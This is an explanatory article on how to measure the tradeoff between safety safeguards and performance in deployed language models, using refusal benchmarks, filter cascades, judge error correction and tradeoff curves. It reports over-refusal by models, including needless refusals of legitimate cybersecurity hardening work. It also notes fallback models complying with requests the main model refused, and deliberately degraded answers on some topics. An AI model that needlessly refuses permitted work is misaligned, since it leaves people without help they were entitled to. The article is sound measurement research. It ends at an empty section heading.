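# Measuring the tradeoff between safety and performance in deployed language models, and whether it holds from release to release

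## What a deployed language model consists of and what is traded

A language model is a neural network that produces text one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time. Its behaviour depends on its weights, the billions of numbers that training adjusts. A company that offers a model to the public adds standing instructions, filters that inspect requests and answers, sometimes a weaker second model, and the software that runs all of it. The weights and these additions make up the deployed system, which is everything that shapes the answer a user gets.

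Some of the components are safeguards, which are meant to prevent harmful answers. They also block or weaken some harmless answers, and they take time and computing power. The tradeoff between safety and performance is the relation between the harmful answers the safeguards prevent and these drawbacks. Developers change the components at different times, so a tradeoff measured in June may no longer describe the system in September.

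### One request, step by step

Suppose a network administrator asks Claude Fable 5.2 for a script that lists the open ports on their company's servers. The request is harmless, but an attacker could ask for the same script in the same words. Anthropic released Fable 5.2 on 9 November 2026 with strong safeguards on cybersecurity and biology, according to *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (Anthropic, 2026).

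The application combines the request with a system prompt, a block of standing instructions that users normally do not see. A system prompt can act as a safeguard by instructing the model to refuse requests on certain subjects. A badly chosen instruction can also worsen answers that have nothing to do with safety.

An input classifier then reads the request. A safety classifier, or filter, is a separate model that scores text for likely harm and flags it if the score passes a threshold. It can mistakenly flag the administrator's request or miss an attacker's. A lower threshold flags more requests from both attackers and administrators.

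If the request passes the filter, the main model writes an answer. Developers train this model to refuse harmful requests, so the safeguard at this stage is in the model's weights. Like a filter, the model can mistakenly refuse a harmless request or allow a harmful one.

Further classifiers check the answer while the model is still writing it. *Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) describes one design, built at Anthropic to block help with chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. A classifier given only the answer can miss harm that depends on the question, so the design uses an exchange classifier, which scores each new batch of tokens together with the request. Running a large classifier on all traffic takes a lot of computing power, so the system uses two in a cascade. The first needs less computing power and screens everything. It passes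 suspicious exchanges, about 10% of traffic in one version, to a more accurate second classifier, and only the second can block an answer. A false alarm from the first classifier therefore uses extra computing power but doesn't block an answer by itself. However, a harmful exchange that the first classifier misses never reaches the second.

When a classifier flags an exchange, the system either refuses or sends the request to a less capable model, called the fallback. In most Claude applications, according to Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2*, flagged cybersecurity requests go to Claude Opus 4.8 and flagged biology requests go to Claude Opus 5. Customers who use the API, which connects the model to their own software, must set up the fallback themselves. So the administrator may get a decent script from the weaker model in one product but no script in another.

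A fallback can fail on safety too. In *The Cage Is in the Table Now*, the blogger paddo (2026) quotes a finding from the Fable 5.1 system card, Anthropic's published test results for that release, that the fallback models sometimes complied with requests the main model would have refused. A filter that reroutes a request also prevents the main model from refusing it.

### The meanings of performance

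"Performance" covers at least three things. Task capability is how well the system does the jobs it attempts. Willingness is how often it attempts benign jobs. The third is speed and price, which affect whether an answer is worth having.

Benchmarks, the standard sets of test tasks, often mix capability with willingness. On OSWorld (operating a computer) and AutomationBench (business workflows), Fable 5.1 received a zero on every task where certain safeguards intervened, according to paddo's report on the system card. The total score therefore doesn't distinguish blocked tasks from failed ones. Suppose a system's main model solves 60% of the tasks it attempts, but filters intercept a random 10% of tasks and pass them to a fallback that solves 40% of those. The main model's capability is 60% however the test is scored, but the system scores 0.9 × 60% + 0.1 × 40% = 58% if the fallback's solutions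 count, and 54% if the tester counts every intercepted task as a failure.

Speed can change as much as the score does. OpenAI reports that its GPT-6 Astra scored 72.6% on OSWorld 2.0 at roughly 40 minutes per task, while the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol scored 65.7% at roughly 75 minutes. Users can also pay for speed. Fable 5.2 costs $8 per million input tokens and $40 per million output tokens, and a mode that runs up to 2.5 times as fast costs twice as much.

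Safeguards use some of this budget even when they block nothing. The filters that Sharma and colleagues (2025) tested in *Constitutional Classifiers* added 23.7% to the computation needed for an answer. Cunningham and colleagues later built a system that needs about a fortieth of the computation of their first exchange classifier, though that classifier needed about 50% more computation than the older design. OpenAI monitors all of Astra's outside work with tools for misaligned behaviour, "with significant compute cost".

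### Training and intervention

Training is one of two ways a safeguard can lower a model's capability or its willingness to answer. It changes the weights, which changes the answers to every request from every user. The model may learn to refuse harmless requests that resemble harmful ones, and it may get worse at skills unrelated to safety. The developer cannot remove these effects for a trusted customer without supplying different weights.

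An intervention blocks or reroutes particular answers without changing the model's weights. It does not reduce capability on the requests it does not affect, and the developer can lift it for some users. Anthropic does this with Claude Mythos, which has the same weights as Claude Fable but fewer filters.

For Astra, OpenAI both trained the model to refuse harmful cyber requests more reliably and added monitoring that can halt activity that looks unauthorised. Some interventions neither stop a request nor reroute it. When Anthropic launched Fable 5 in June 2026, the system also gave deliberately worse answers to requests about building cutting-edge AI, according to *Behold Mythos!*, an article from the education company DeepLearning.AI. Counting refusals would not detect those worse answers.

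### The alignment tax

Researchers call the capability a model loses through such measures an alignment tax. Aligning a model means making it behave as people intend. Wiktionary's entry for *alignment tax* traces the term to a 2019 talk by the AI researcher Paul Christiano, who credited the idea to the writer Eliezer Yudkowsky.

An early measurement, in *A General Language Assistant as a Laboratory for Alignment* (Askell, Bai and colleagues, 2021), compared models' test scores with and without a long prompt containing fourteen sample conversations with a polite, helpful and accurate assistant. On two tests of Python programming, the prompt lowered the scores of small models and raised those of the two largest, which had 13 and 52 billion parameters (weights). On Lambada, a test of predicting the last word of a passage, the prompt slightly lowered scores at every model size. Changes in the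 format of the questions affected Lambada scores much more than the prompt did, which is a reason not to read much into small drops.

In *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*, Ouyang, Wu and colleagues (2022) aligned OpenAI's GPT-3 by training its weights on people's rankings of its answers, and called the result InstructGPT. People preferred the largest InstructGPT's answers to GPT-3's 85% of the time, but scores fell on two tests of reading comprehension (SQuAD and DROP), a test of common sense (HellaSwag) and translation from French. The team then mixed some of GPT-3's original text-prediction training into the new training. This reduced the declines on all four tests and raised the HellaSwag score above GPT-3's, though the reading comprehension and translation scores remained below GPT-3's. Increasing the penalty for drifting from the starting model worked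 less well.

The size of this tax depended on which tasks were tested. Classification and question answering made up only about 18% of what OpenAI's customers did with the models, while open-ended writing and brainstorming made up about 57%, so reading-comprehension tests were a poor measure of how much performance those customers lost.

Both papers compare two versions of a single component, so one figure was enough for them. It is not enough for a system with several components. At the launch of Fable 5, Anthropic reported that more than 95% of sessions involved no fallback and that in those sessions Fable 5 performed effectively like Mythos 5. Most requests about biology and chemistry, however, went to Opus 4.8. Someone writing marketing copy probably lost nothing, while a biologist lost most of the use of the new model, and an average over the two would not describe what either of them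 experienced. The comparison with Mythos 5 also leaves out any capability lost in training, since both systems have the same weights.

### Why a model name does not identify a system

Each component can change without the others, and only some of the changes bring a new name.

| Component | An example of a change | New model name? |
|---|---|---|
| Weights | Fable 5 to Fable 5.1, September 2026 | Yes |
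| Safety classifiers | Anthropic updated Fable 5's biology filters to reduce false alarms | No |
| Fallback model | Flagged biology requests went to Opus 4.8 under Fable 5 and go to Opus 5 under Fable 5.2 | Yes, along with new weights |
| System prompt | A new line in Claude Code limited the length of answers | No |
| Serving software | A bug in Claude Code deleted the model's earlier reasoning | No |

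Anthropic's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports* describes three such changes to Claude Code, the company's programming assistant, in the spring of 2026. On 4 March the company lowered the default reasoning effort, which governs how long the model works on a problem before answering, because long waits made the program look frozen. It reversed this on 7 April after users complained. On 26 March it shipped an update meant to clear old reasoning once from any session that had been idle for an hour. Because of a bug, the update cleared the reasoning again at every later turn, and the model continued without a record of why it had taken its earlier steps.

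The third change, on 16 April, was an instruction to keep final responses to 100 words unless the task required more. Several weeks of internal tests had shown no harm from it. A broader set of tests later showed a 3% drop on one evaluation for both Opus 4.6 and Opus 4.7, and the company removed the instruction.

The changes did not affect customers who used the same models through the API, so two people who both said they were using Opus 4.6 in early April could have been using different systems. None of the three changes was a safeguard. If Anthropic had also updated a filter in those weeks, a tester comparing scores before and after could easily have blamed the filter for the drop. A score therefore needs a record of the product, the date, the effort setting, and whether the filters and the fallback were on.

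### Rates, samples and confidence intervals

Anthropic at first struggled to distinguish the complaints about Claude Code from normal variation in user feedback. Every comparison between systems has the same problem, and the usual tools for dealing with it are simple.

A rate is a count divided by a total, such as the number of refused conversations divided by all conversations. Testers can rarely examine all of them, so they draw a sample and use its rate as an estimate. Another sample would give a somewhat different estimate. A 95% confidence interval expresses this uncertainty as a range, calculated by a method that would capture the true rate in about 95 of 100 repeated samples.

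Sharma and colleagues ran their filters on 5,000 randomly chosen conversations from Claude.ai. The refusal rate rose by 0.38 percentage points, or about 19 conversations. If p is the rate in the sample and n the number of conversations, the textbook interval is

p ± 1.96 × √(p(1 − p)/n) = 0.0038 ± 1.96 × √(0.0038 × 0.9962/5,000) ≈ 0.0038 ± 0.0017,

which runs from 0.21% to 0.55%. This formula is rough when the count is small. The Wilson interval, a standard alternative for rare events, runs from 0.24% to 0.59%. The filters might thus have stopped one extra conversation in 420 or one in 170, and the sample cannot settle which. To halve the width of the interval, a tester needs about four times as many conversations.

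Measuring rarer events requires larger samples. Cunningham and colleagues' newer filters flagged 0.05% of real traffic. At that rate, a sample of 5,000 conversations would contain 2.5 flagged ones on average, and about one in twelve such samples would contain none.

The interval accounts only for random sampling error. The 5,000 conversations came from free and Pro users of Claude.ai, so they are weak evidence about a company that sends chemistry questions through the API, even if the interval is narrow.

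The interruption rate also depends on the unit counted. Anthropic's figure of under 5% for Fable 5 is a share of sessions, and a session can contain many requests. If each request had an independent 0.5% chance of setting off a filter, a session of ten requests would have a chance of 1 − 0.995¹⁰, or about 4.9%, of at least one interruption. A relative figure also leaves the starting rate unknown. According to paddo, Anthropic reported 60% fewer false alarms from Fable 5.1's cyber filters, which could mean a fall from 5% to 2% of benign requests or from 0.5% to 0.2%.

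## Measuring harmful answers and needless refusals

Two rates describe what safeguards prevent and what they block by mistake. The harmful compliance rate is the share of harmful requests that a system answers in a harmful way. The over-refusal rate is the share of benign requests that it refuses, blocks or reroutes. In symbols, with the bar read as "given",

harmful compliance rate = P(harmful answer | harmful request)

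over-refusal rate = P(refusal, block or reroute | benign request).

Suppose a tester tries two models on 200 harmful and 200 benign requests. Model A gives 2 harmful answers and refuses 80 benign requests, so its harmful compliance rate is 1% and its over-refusal rate is 40%. Model B gives 10 harmful answers and refuses 4 benign requests, so its rates are 5% and 2%. Someone who saw only one of these rates would choose a different model depending on which rate it was. A system that nobody should deploy can also have a perfect score on one rate. A program that replies "I can't help with that" to every message has a harmful compliance rate of zero, and a model that obeys every message has an over-refusal rate of zero.

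A model can answer a harmful request safely, for example by correcting a false premise or giving only the safe part of what the user wanted, and some developers now train models to do this. Testers therefore need at least three labels: refusal, safe answer and harmful answer. Calculating the rate of harmful answers by subtracting the refusal rate from 100% would count the safe answers as harmful.

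Testing firms score rerouted requests in different ways. *Claude's Benchmark Problems*, a DeepLearning.AI article, reports that for Claude Fable 5, Artificial Analysis counted the fallback's answers, while Vals AI published two sets of scores, one counting those answers and the other counting every refusal as a failure. Under the definition above, a rerouted benign request is an over-refusal even if the fallback answers it well, so it helps to report rerouted and refused requests separately.

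### Writing the test requests

Models refuse few ordinary requests, so a random sample of such requests reveals little about over-refusal. Test writers therefore use benign requests that resemble harmful ones. *XSTest* (Röttger, Kirk and colleagues, 2023) contains 250 of these, written by hand, with 25 of each of ten types. One type uses words that have a second, harmful meaning, as in a question about killing a Python process (a running computer program). Other types cover violence in video games, historical events and the private details of fictional characters.

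The team then turned the safe questions into 200 harmful ones by changing as few words as possible, for example by replacing the Python process with a person. These contrast pairs can be used to identify models that answer everything, and they help to distinguish a model that responds to the meaning of the request from one that reacts to the word "kill".

Meta's Llama 2, with its original system prompt, fully refused 38% of the safe questions and partly refused another 21.6%. Without the system prompt, it fully refused 14% and partly refused 15.6%. Neither version fully answered any of the harmful questions, so the system prompt added many needless refusals with almost no safety benefit that this test could detect. Mistral 7B, by contrast, answered nearly all the safe questions and most of the harmful ones.

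XSTest soon became too easy. *OR-Bench* (Cui, Chiang and colleagues, 2024) pointed out that Llama-3-70B could answer nearly all of XSTest's safe questions. Researchers still use it, for instance in *Internalizing Safety Understanding in Large Reasoning Models via Verification* (2026). *When AI Benchmarks Plateau* (2026) found that nearly half of the 60 language-model benchmarks it examined were also saturated, meaning that they no longer distinguished models well. If a model refuses none of XSTest's 250 safe questions, the 95% Wilson interval for its refusal rate reaches up to 1.5%, and XSTest can't show whether the model's successor is any better, although it can still show whether the successor is much worse.

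Cui and colleagues wanted a larger and harder test, so they had models write it:

1. Mixtral 8x7B, a model with few safety restrictions, wrote 2,000 toxic prompts in each of ten categories, such as violence and privacy.
2. After the team removed duplicates, Mixtral rewrote each prompt into five that should be safe but look suspicious.
3. Three other models voted on whether each rewritten prompt was really safe, and the team kept those that a majority accepted.

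This produced about 80,000 benign prompts. The team also made a hard subset of about 1,000 prompts that at least three of the largest or newest models had rejected, and added 600 toxic prompts to identify models that answer everything.

Some of the prompts labeled benign are probably toxic. In a comparison with experts' labels, the voting models accepted 96% of safe prompts but also 16% of toxic ones. If 100 of every 1,000 rewritten prompts were toxic, the vote would keep 900 × 0.96 = 864 safe prompts and 100 × 0.16 = 16 toxic ones, so 16/880, or 1.8%, of the result would be toxic. Cui and colleagues put the real share of toxic prompts before the vote below 10%, so 1.8% is a high estimate. At that rate, though, a set of 80,000 would contain about 1,450 toxic prompts, more than the whole hard subset. Models are right to refuse toxic prompts, and a subset chosen from prompts that models refuse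 would tend to include them. Some of the "over-refusals" on the hard subset may therefore be correct refusals.

Researchers now use OR-Bench to test filters as well as models, as in *Trust The Typical* (2026). Stanford AIMS Lab's *OR-Bench* page gives results for 26 older models on a sample of 150 benign and 150 toxic prompts. Each model's score is the share of prompts it handled as desired, by answering benign ones and refusing toxic ones. A model that refused everything would score 0.50, as would one that answered everything. Llama-2-70B and Claude 2.1 both scored 0.50.

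Tests built from short questions with alarming words, such as XSTest, also leave out much professional work. *Defensive Refusal Bias*, a study of legitimate cybersecurity requests, found that models refused 43.8% of requests to harden a system against attack and 34.3% of requests to analyse malware. Models refused more often when users said they had authorisation. A model with a good XSTest score could therefore still refuse many of a network administrator's legitimate requests.

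Developers also keep their own sets of harmful and benign requests and publish the results in system cards. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 has separate results for single harmful requests, single benign requests and longer conversations. OpenAI has a standard set and a harder "challenge" set. Its automatic grader checks that an answer is not unsafe. A refusal passes that check, so OpenAI also tests for over-refusal. For GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI also took difficult requests from real use and from people who tried to make the model misbehave.

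Publishing the rates of both harmful answers and needless refusals matters because one can fall while the other rises. Anthropic found that, in Claude Code, Claude Sonnet 5 refused malicious cybersecurity requests much more reliably than Sonnet 4.6 but also refused more benign ones.

Results also depend on which parts of the system a developer tested. Anthropic ran its standard safety tests on Mythos 5.1, which rarely refused benign requests about sensitive topics. Fable 5.1 users may see more refusals, because Fable's extra filters block some benign cybersecurity work as a precaution.

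### Grading the answers

The easiest way to find refusals is to search the answers for phrases such as "I cannot". Röttger and colleagues compared this method with a GPT-4 judge and with their own reading of every answer. The table shows the share of XSTest's safe questions that each method counted as fully or partly refused.

| System | Human readers | Keyword search | GPT-4 judge |
|---|---|---|---|
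| Llama 2, original system prompt | 59.6% | 48.4% | 36.0% |
| Llama 2, no system prompt | 29.6% | 26.8% | 16.0% |
| Mistral 7B, safety system prompt | 18.8% | 15.2% | 9.6% |
| GPT-4 | 8.4% | 13.2% | 6.4% |
| Mistral 7B, no system prompt | 1.6% | 1.6% | 0% |

All three methods rank the systems in the same order, but the size of the differences varies by method. Removing Llama 2's system prompt lowered the refusal rate by 30 percentage points according to the human readers and by 20 according to the GPT-4 judge, which missed most partial refusals. Keyword search overcounted GPT-4's refusals, including an answer about disposing of a dead hamster that began by saying sorry for the loss.

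Researchers still use keyword search to count over-refusals because a grader that looks for harm can't detect them. *Beyond Shallow Alignment (2026)* used Llama Guard 3, a safety classifier, to count harmful answers and keyword search to count over-refusals on XSTest. Llama Guard would label a refusal to explain how to kill a Python process as safe, because the refusal contains nothing harmful.

Model judges sometimes refuse to grade answers. For *HELM Safety*, a set of standardised safety tests, Kaiyom, Ahmed and colleagues tried several judges on answers from DBRX, a model that often complied with harmful requests. GPT-4o graded every answer, but Claude 3.5 Sonnet graded only 72.8%, mostly because it declined to grade harmful text. Dropping the ungraded answers makes the harmful compliance rate too low, because the most harmful answers are the most likely to be missing. When 11 answers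 from Mistral 7B went ungraded for the same reason, Röttger and colleagues counted them all as full compliance.

### An audit of 21 models

In *The Refusal-Compliance Tradeoff*, Al Hasan and Biswas (2026) made the largest recent comparison of the two rates, testing 21 open-weight models, whose weights anyone can download, on four benchmarks. Besides XSTest and OR-Bench, they used ToxiGen, which has about 250,000 prompts concerning demographic groups, half of them toxic, and BOLD, which has 7,201 benign prompts based on Wikipedia. Llama-3.3-70B classified each answer as a refusal, a safe answer or a harmful answer. Al Hasan and Biswas ran the models directly, so the results don't include the effects of filters that a commercial service might add.

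| Model, on OR-Bench | Over-refusal rate | Harmful compliance rate |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen-2.5-7B | 0.80% | 0.16% |
| Falcon3-7B | 9.47% | 0.00% |
| Llama-3-8B | 11.12% | 0.30% |
| DeepSeek-R1-7B | 0.26% | 29.71% |
| Airavata-7B | 40.70% | 11.70% |

Llama-3-8B refused about fourteen times as many benign prompts as Qwen-2.5-7B without being measurably safer. Airavata did badly on both needless refusals and harmful answers. Across the models, the two rates had almost no correlation (−0.032), and Al Hasan and Biswas conclude that one can learn essentially nothing about a model's harmful answers from its refusals.

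That conclusion depends heavily on Airavata. Without it, the correlation in the published OR-Bench rates is about −0.40. Models with more needless refusals tended to give fewer harmful answers, as one would expect from a tradeoff. With only twenty models, this correlation could be due to chance, but the data don't show that the two rates are independent either.

In 2024, Cui and colleagues found a rank correlation of 0.89 between refusing toxic prompts and refusing benign ones across 32 models. They counted only refusals, so a safe answer to a toxic prompt did not count as safe. They also used the hard subset and a different group of models. Neither correlation shows what happens when a developer makes one system stricter, because models from different companies differ in much more than strictness.

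A measured refusal rate depends as much on the prompts as on the model. Llama-3-8B refused 4.2% of the benign prompts in XSTest, 11.1% in OR-Bench and 17.1% in ToxiGen. Cui and colleagues measured a 69.3% refusal rate for the same model on OR-Bench's hard subset. None of these figures is an estimate of how often the model refuses ordinary users.

The choice of judge matters mainly when measuring harmful answers. A second judge, Qwen-2.5-32B, agreed almost perfectly with the first about over-refusal (a correlation of 0.990) but much less about harmful compliance (0.356). On ToxiGen, the first judge gave Llama-3.1-8B a harmful compliance rate of 0.11% and the second gave it 1.12%. The two judges disagreed most about answers with partial disclaimers or indirect help.

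One of the researchers checked 50 answers on which the judges disagreed, but the check doesn't settle which judge was better. The researcher reportedly sided with the first judge on 47 answers and with the second on 41. With one label per answer, those counts could total at most 50, but they total 88.

#### Adjusting for the mix of prompts

The audit also compared refusals across demographic groups, adjusting for the share of prompts about each group that were toxic. Suppose a model refuses 40% of toxic prompts and 10% of benign ones, whichever group they mention. If 70% of the prompts about one group are toxic, the model refuses 0.7 × 40% + 0.3 × 10% = 31% of them. With the benchmark's overall mix of half toxic and half benign prompts, the model would refuse 25%. The 6-point difference comes from the mix of prompts, not from any special sensitivity to the group.

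A group's adjusted refusal rate is its refusal rate on toxic prompts times the toxic share of the whole benchmark, plus its refusal rate on benign prompts times the benign share. For Llama-3-8B on ToxiGen, the observed and adjusted rates differed by at most 1.16 points. The adjustment affects only these comparisons between groups, so the two rates in the table above are unchanged.

#### Model generations

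Al Hasan and Biswas also report that refusal and compliance stay fairly stable across generations of a model family. If so, measurements of one release would be a decent guide to the next. But their own numbers only weakly support this. On ToxiGen, the over-refusal rate rose from 6.6% for Llama-2-7B to 17.1% for Llama-3-8B, then fell to 8.6% for Llama-3.1-8B.

On OR-Bench, over-refusal fell from 10.4% for Llama-2-7B to 0.3% for Llama-3.3-70B, while harmful compliance rose from 0% to 4.4%. The second model is ten times as large and graded its own answers, so the change isn't due to the generation alone. The researchers also tested whether the Llama and Qwen families differed more from each other than generations within each family did. The p-values were 0.07 for over-refusal and 0.14 for harmful compliance, both above the usual threshold of 0.05, so the test did not establish a difference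 between the families. It could have missed a real one because it covered only two families and a few generations of each.

### Degrees of harm

Yes-or-no grading treats a mildly insulting answer and detailed instructions for violence as the same failure. *From Prompt Risk to Response Risk* (Hu, Wei and Atluri, 2026), a Microsoft study, used a finer scale. Annotators rated 1,250 requests and the answers to them from GPT-4 or GPT-5.1 as safe or as low, medium or high severity, separately for sexual content, hate, violence and self-harm. Each request and each answer got the highest of its four ratings. The models ran without a system prompt or content filters.

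About 61% of answers were less harmful than the request, 36% were equally harmful and 3% were more harmful. The published counts and rates allow a fuller breakdown.

| | Less harmful than the request | Equally harmful | More harmful | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Safe requests | – | 364 | 32 | 396 |
| Harmful requests | 763 | 83 | 8 | 854 |

Most of the 36% are therefore safe requests with safe answers. Only 83 answers were as harmful as the harmful requests they responded to. Another 18 were less harmful than the request but still harmful, so a yes-or-no grader would count them the same as the 8 that were more harmful than the request. Adding these three groups gives 109 harmful answers to 854 harmful requests, a harmful compliance rate of 12.8%.

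That rate leaves out the 32 harmful answers to safe requests. They aren't over-refusals either, so neither standard rate counts them. A filter that reads only the request would also miss them. Of the 32 answers, 29 were rated low harm and 3 medium.

Of the 141 harmful answers, 95 were low in severity, 39 medium and 7 high. If a new version gave the same number of harmful answers but 50 of them were high in severity, its yes-or-no score would not change. The annotators wrote the requests to cover every category and severity, so these shares don't estimate how common harm is among real users.

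### Correcting for a judge's errors

People are too slow to grade millions of answers, but they can grade a sample and measure how often an automatic judge is wrong. Let p be the true share of harmful answers, s the share of harmful answers that the judge flags, and f the share of harmless answers that it flags by mistake. The share it flags in total is

q = s × p + f × (1 − p) = f + p × (s − f),

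and solving for p gives

p = (q − f) / (s − f).

Hu and colleagues' GPT-5 judge provides realistic error rates. It made 5,000 decisions, one for each answer in each of the four categories. Human annotators had found harm in 146 of these cases, and the judge flagged 70 of them, so s = 47.9%. It also flagged 233 of the 4,854 harmless cases, so f = 4.8%. In total, it flagged 6.1% of cases, about twice the true rate of 2.9%.

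Now suppose the same judge flags 8% of cases for another model. The corrected rate is

p = (0.080 − 0.048) / (0.479 − 0.048) ≈ 7.4%.

If the judge flags 5% for that model's next release, the corrected rate is (0.050 − 0.048)/0.431, or about 0.5%. The estimated drop in harm is then more than nine tenths, compared with three eighths from the raw figures.

The second estimate is sensitive to small errors, though. If the judge's false-alarm rate on the new release were 4.3% instead of 4.8%, the corrected rate would be 1.6%, more than three times as high. Dividing by 0.431 also makes the sampling error in q about 2.3 times as large. If the judge flagged only 4% of cases, the formula would give a negative rate, a sign of sampling error or of judge error rates that don't apply to the new answers.

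A judge's error rates may well change between releases. Nearly half of this judge's errors involved educational or explanatory text, so a release that explains its refusals at greater length could produce more false alarms without being any less safe. People should check a fresh sample of answers from each release.

### Most flags can be wrong even when the filter is good

Safety filters make the same two kinds of error as judges, but harmful requests are much rarer in deployment than in a test set. Suppose that 1 request in 10,000 is harmful, and that a filter flags 95% of harmful requests and 0.5% of benign ones. Out of a million requests, it would flag 95 of the 100 harmful ones and about 5,000 of the 999,900 benign ones. Only 1.9% of the flagged requests would be harmful.

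On a test set with 500 harmful and 500 benign requests, the same filter would flag 475 harmful requests and 2 or 3 benign ones, so more than 99% of its flags would be right. Its error rates are unchanged, so the difference comes entirely from the base rate, the share of requests that are harmful.

The filter is still informative, because a flagged request is about 190 times as likely to be harmful as a random request. Whether that justifies the false alarms depends on what the system does with flagged requests. If it refuses them all, it blocks 95 harmful requests and about 5,000 benign ones, and lets 5 harmful ones through. False alarms matter much less at the first stage of a cascade like Cunningham and colleagues', where a flag doesn't block the request. A single filter could flag only about 1 in 10,500 benign requests if half of its flags were to be correct.

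## The tradeoff curve: telling a better system from a stricter one

Raising a filter's threshold reduces its false alarms, but it also lets more harmful requests through. A tradeoff curve shows both effects by plotting one system's safety and performance scores as its strictness varies. It helps a tester tell whether a new version is better than the old one or only stricter.

### One filter at several thresholds

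Suppose a filter scores requests from 0 to 1 for likely harm, and a tester runs it on ten harmful and ten benign requests.

| Requests | Scores |
|---|---|
| Harmful | 0.97, 0.92, 0.80, 0.76, 0.72, 0.56, 0.52, 0.36, 0.32, 0.12 |
| Benign | 0.85, 0.66, 0.60, 0.44, 0.40, 0.28, 0.24, 0.18, 0.06, 0.03 |

The system blocks every request that scores at or above the threshold. For simplicity, we assume that the main model fully answers everything else. At a threshold of 0.5, the filter blocks seven harmful requests and three benign ones, so the harmful compliance rate and the over-refusal rate are both 30%. The next table gives both rates at five thresholds for this filter and a newer one that scores the same requests differently.

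| Threshold | Old filter: harmful compliance | Old filter: over-refusal | New filter: harmful compliance | New filter: over-refusal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 80% | 0% | 70% | 0% |
| 0.7 | 50% | 10% | 30% | 0% |
| 0.5 | 30% | 30% | 20% | 10% |
| 0.3 | 10% | 50% | 0% | 30% |
| 0.1 | 0% | 80% | 0% | 70% |

Plotting one rate against the other gives each filter's tradeoff curve. (Statisticians usually plot the share of harmful requests caught rather than missed, and call the result an ROC curve.) The tradeoff exists because the scores of benign and harmful requests overlap. The old filter gave one benign request a score of 0.85, higher than eight of the harmful ones, so it can't catch any of those eight without also blocking the benign one.

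### Stricter or better

Lowering the old filter's threshold from 0.7 to 0.3 cuts harmful compliance from 50% to 10% but raises over-refusal from 10% to 50%. This moves the filter along the tradeoff curve without making it any better at recognising harm.

The new filter shifts the curve because it is better at telling harmful requests from benign ones. When each filter blocks 10% of benign requests, the old one lets through 50% of harmful requests and the new one lets through 20%. When each blocks 30% of benign requests, the old one lets through 30% of harmful requests and the new one lets through none.

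These comparisons are made at equal over-refusal rates rather than at equal thresholds, because training can change every score a filter gives. Here, the new filter at 0.5 blocks as many benign requests as the old one at 0.7.

One pair of rates per release is often not enough to tell whether a system is better or just stricter. Suppose a developer replaces an old filter, set at a threshold of 0.7, with a new one set at 0.3. Harmful compliance falls from 50% to 0%, but over-refusal rises from 10% to 30%. The new filter might just be stricter. To find out, the tester would have to lower the old filter's threshold until its over-refusal rate is also 30%. At that setting, the old filter still lets through 30% of harmful requests, compared with none for the new one, so the new filter is better. If both rates fall between releases by more than sampling error can explain, the curve has shifted and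 this extra test is unnecessary. A fall in false alarms alone, such as the 60% drop that Anthropic reported for Fable 5.1's cyber filters, could come from a better filter or a higher threshold.

A model's trained refusals have no threshold to adjust, but developers can vary the training instead. Mou, Zhou and colleagues (2025), in *Decoupling Safety into Orthogonal Subspace*, mixed 4,000 safety examples with between 4,000 and 20,000 general ones. Adding general examples preserved more of the models' capability but left them resisting fewer jailbreaks, which are prompts written to get around a model's safeguards. Each point on such a curve is a separately trained model, so moving along the curve takes another training run.

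### The frontier

One system dominates another if it is at least as good on both safety and performance and better on at least one. The frontier is the set of achievable combinations where neither can rise without the other falling.

*MANAGERBENCH* (Simhi, Herzig and colleagues, 2025) tests models on two kinds of management decision. In 1,428 scenarios, the model can reach a business goal only by harming people. In another 1,012, reaching the goal damages only cheap, replaceable objects such as furniture. Harm avoidance is the share of the first set in which the model protects people, and pragmatism is the share of the second set in which it pursues the goal.

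| Model | Harm avoidance | Pragmatism |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 95.9% | 12.9% |
| GPT-5, low reasoning effort | 88.7% | 41.5% |
| GPT-5, high reasoning effort | 87.5% | 44.1% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro, unlimited thinking | 56.0% | 84.6% |
| GPT-4o | 44.1% | 97.3% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro, limited thinking | 34.3% | 48.4% |
| Qwen-3-32B | 20.5% | 97.4% |
| Qwen-3-8B | 6.9% | 98.3% |

Gemini with unlimited thinking dominates Gemini with limited thinking. Part of that gap may come from format, because the limited version often failed to state a choice as instructed, and Simhi and colleagues counted that as wrong. No model in the group dominates any of the other seven. But Qwen-3-32B leads GPT-4o on pragmatism by only 0.1 points, about one scenario, and trails it by more than 23 points on harm avoidance. A lead that small could be sampling error, and a tester who ignores such error will place too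 many systems on the frontier.

This is also only the frontier of the models tested in 2025. A later model could dominate all of them.

### Curves that cross

The tradeoff curves of two filters can cross. Suppose that at 1% over-refusal, filter A lets through 20% of harmful requests and filter B lets through 35%, but at 10% over-refusal, A lets through 15% and B lets through 5%. Filter A is better for a service that can tolerate little over-refusal, and filter B is better for one that can tolerate more.

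A common summary is the area under the ROC curve, which equals the chance that a random harmful request scores higher than a random benign one. The old filter in the example above ranks 73 of the 100 pairs correctly, so its area is 0.73. The area counts every threshold, including those that would block most benign requests, so the filter with the larger area can be worse at every setting a developer would use. It is safer to compare the filters only over the range of over-refusal that would be acceptable for the service.

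### Choosing an operating point

The best point on a curve depends on how costly each error is and how common harmful requests are. Let h be the share of requests that are harmful, and let a harmful answer cost C times as much as a needless refusal. The average cost per request, measured in needless refusals, is

h × C × harmful compliance rate + (1 − h) × over-refusal rate.

The table applies this to the old filter with C = 2,000, for two services with 10,000 requests each.

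| Threshold | Cost with 10 harmful requests | Cost with 1 harmful request |
|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 16,000 | 1,600 |
| 0.7 | 10,999 | 2,000 |
| 0.5 | 8,997 | 3,600 |
| 0.3 | 6,995 | 5,200 |
| 0.1 | 7,992 | 7,999 |

The first service should set its threshold at 0.3 and the second at 0.9, although both use the same filter and give a harmful answer the same weight relative to a refusal. A stricter threshold is worthwhile as long as the harm it prevents outweighs the extra refusals. For the first service, going from 0.5 to 0.3 prevents two harmful answers, worth 4,000 refusals, and blocks 1,998 more benign requests. Going from 0.3 to 0.1 prevents one more harmful answer, worth 2,000 refusals, but blocks 2,997 more benign requests.

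Nobody knows C precisely, and it differs greatly between a mild insult and help with a weapon. A developer can instead cap one rate and minimise the other, or block some probably benign requests as a safety margin. The share of harmful requests can also change, because a service that blocks little may attract more attackers.

### Single scores that reward strictness

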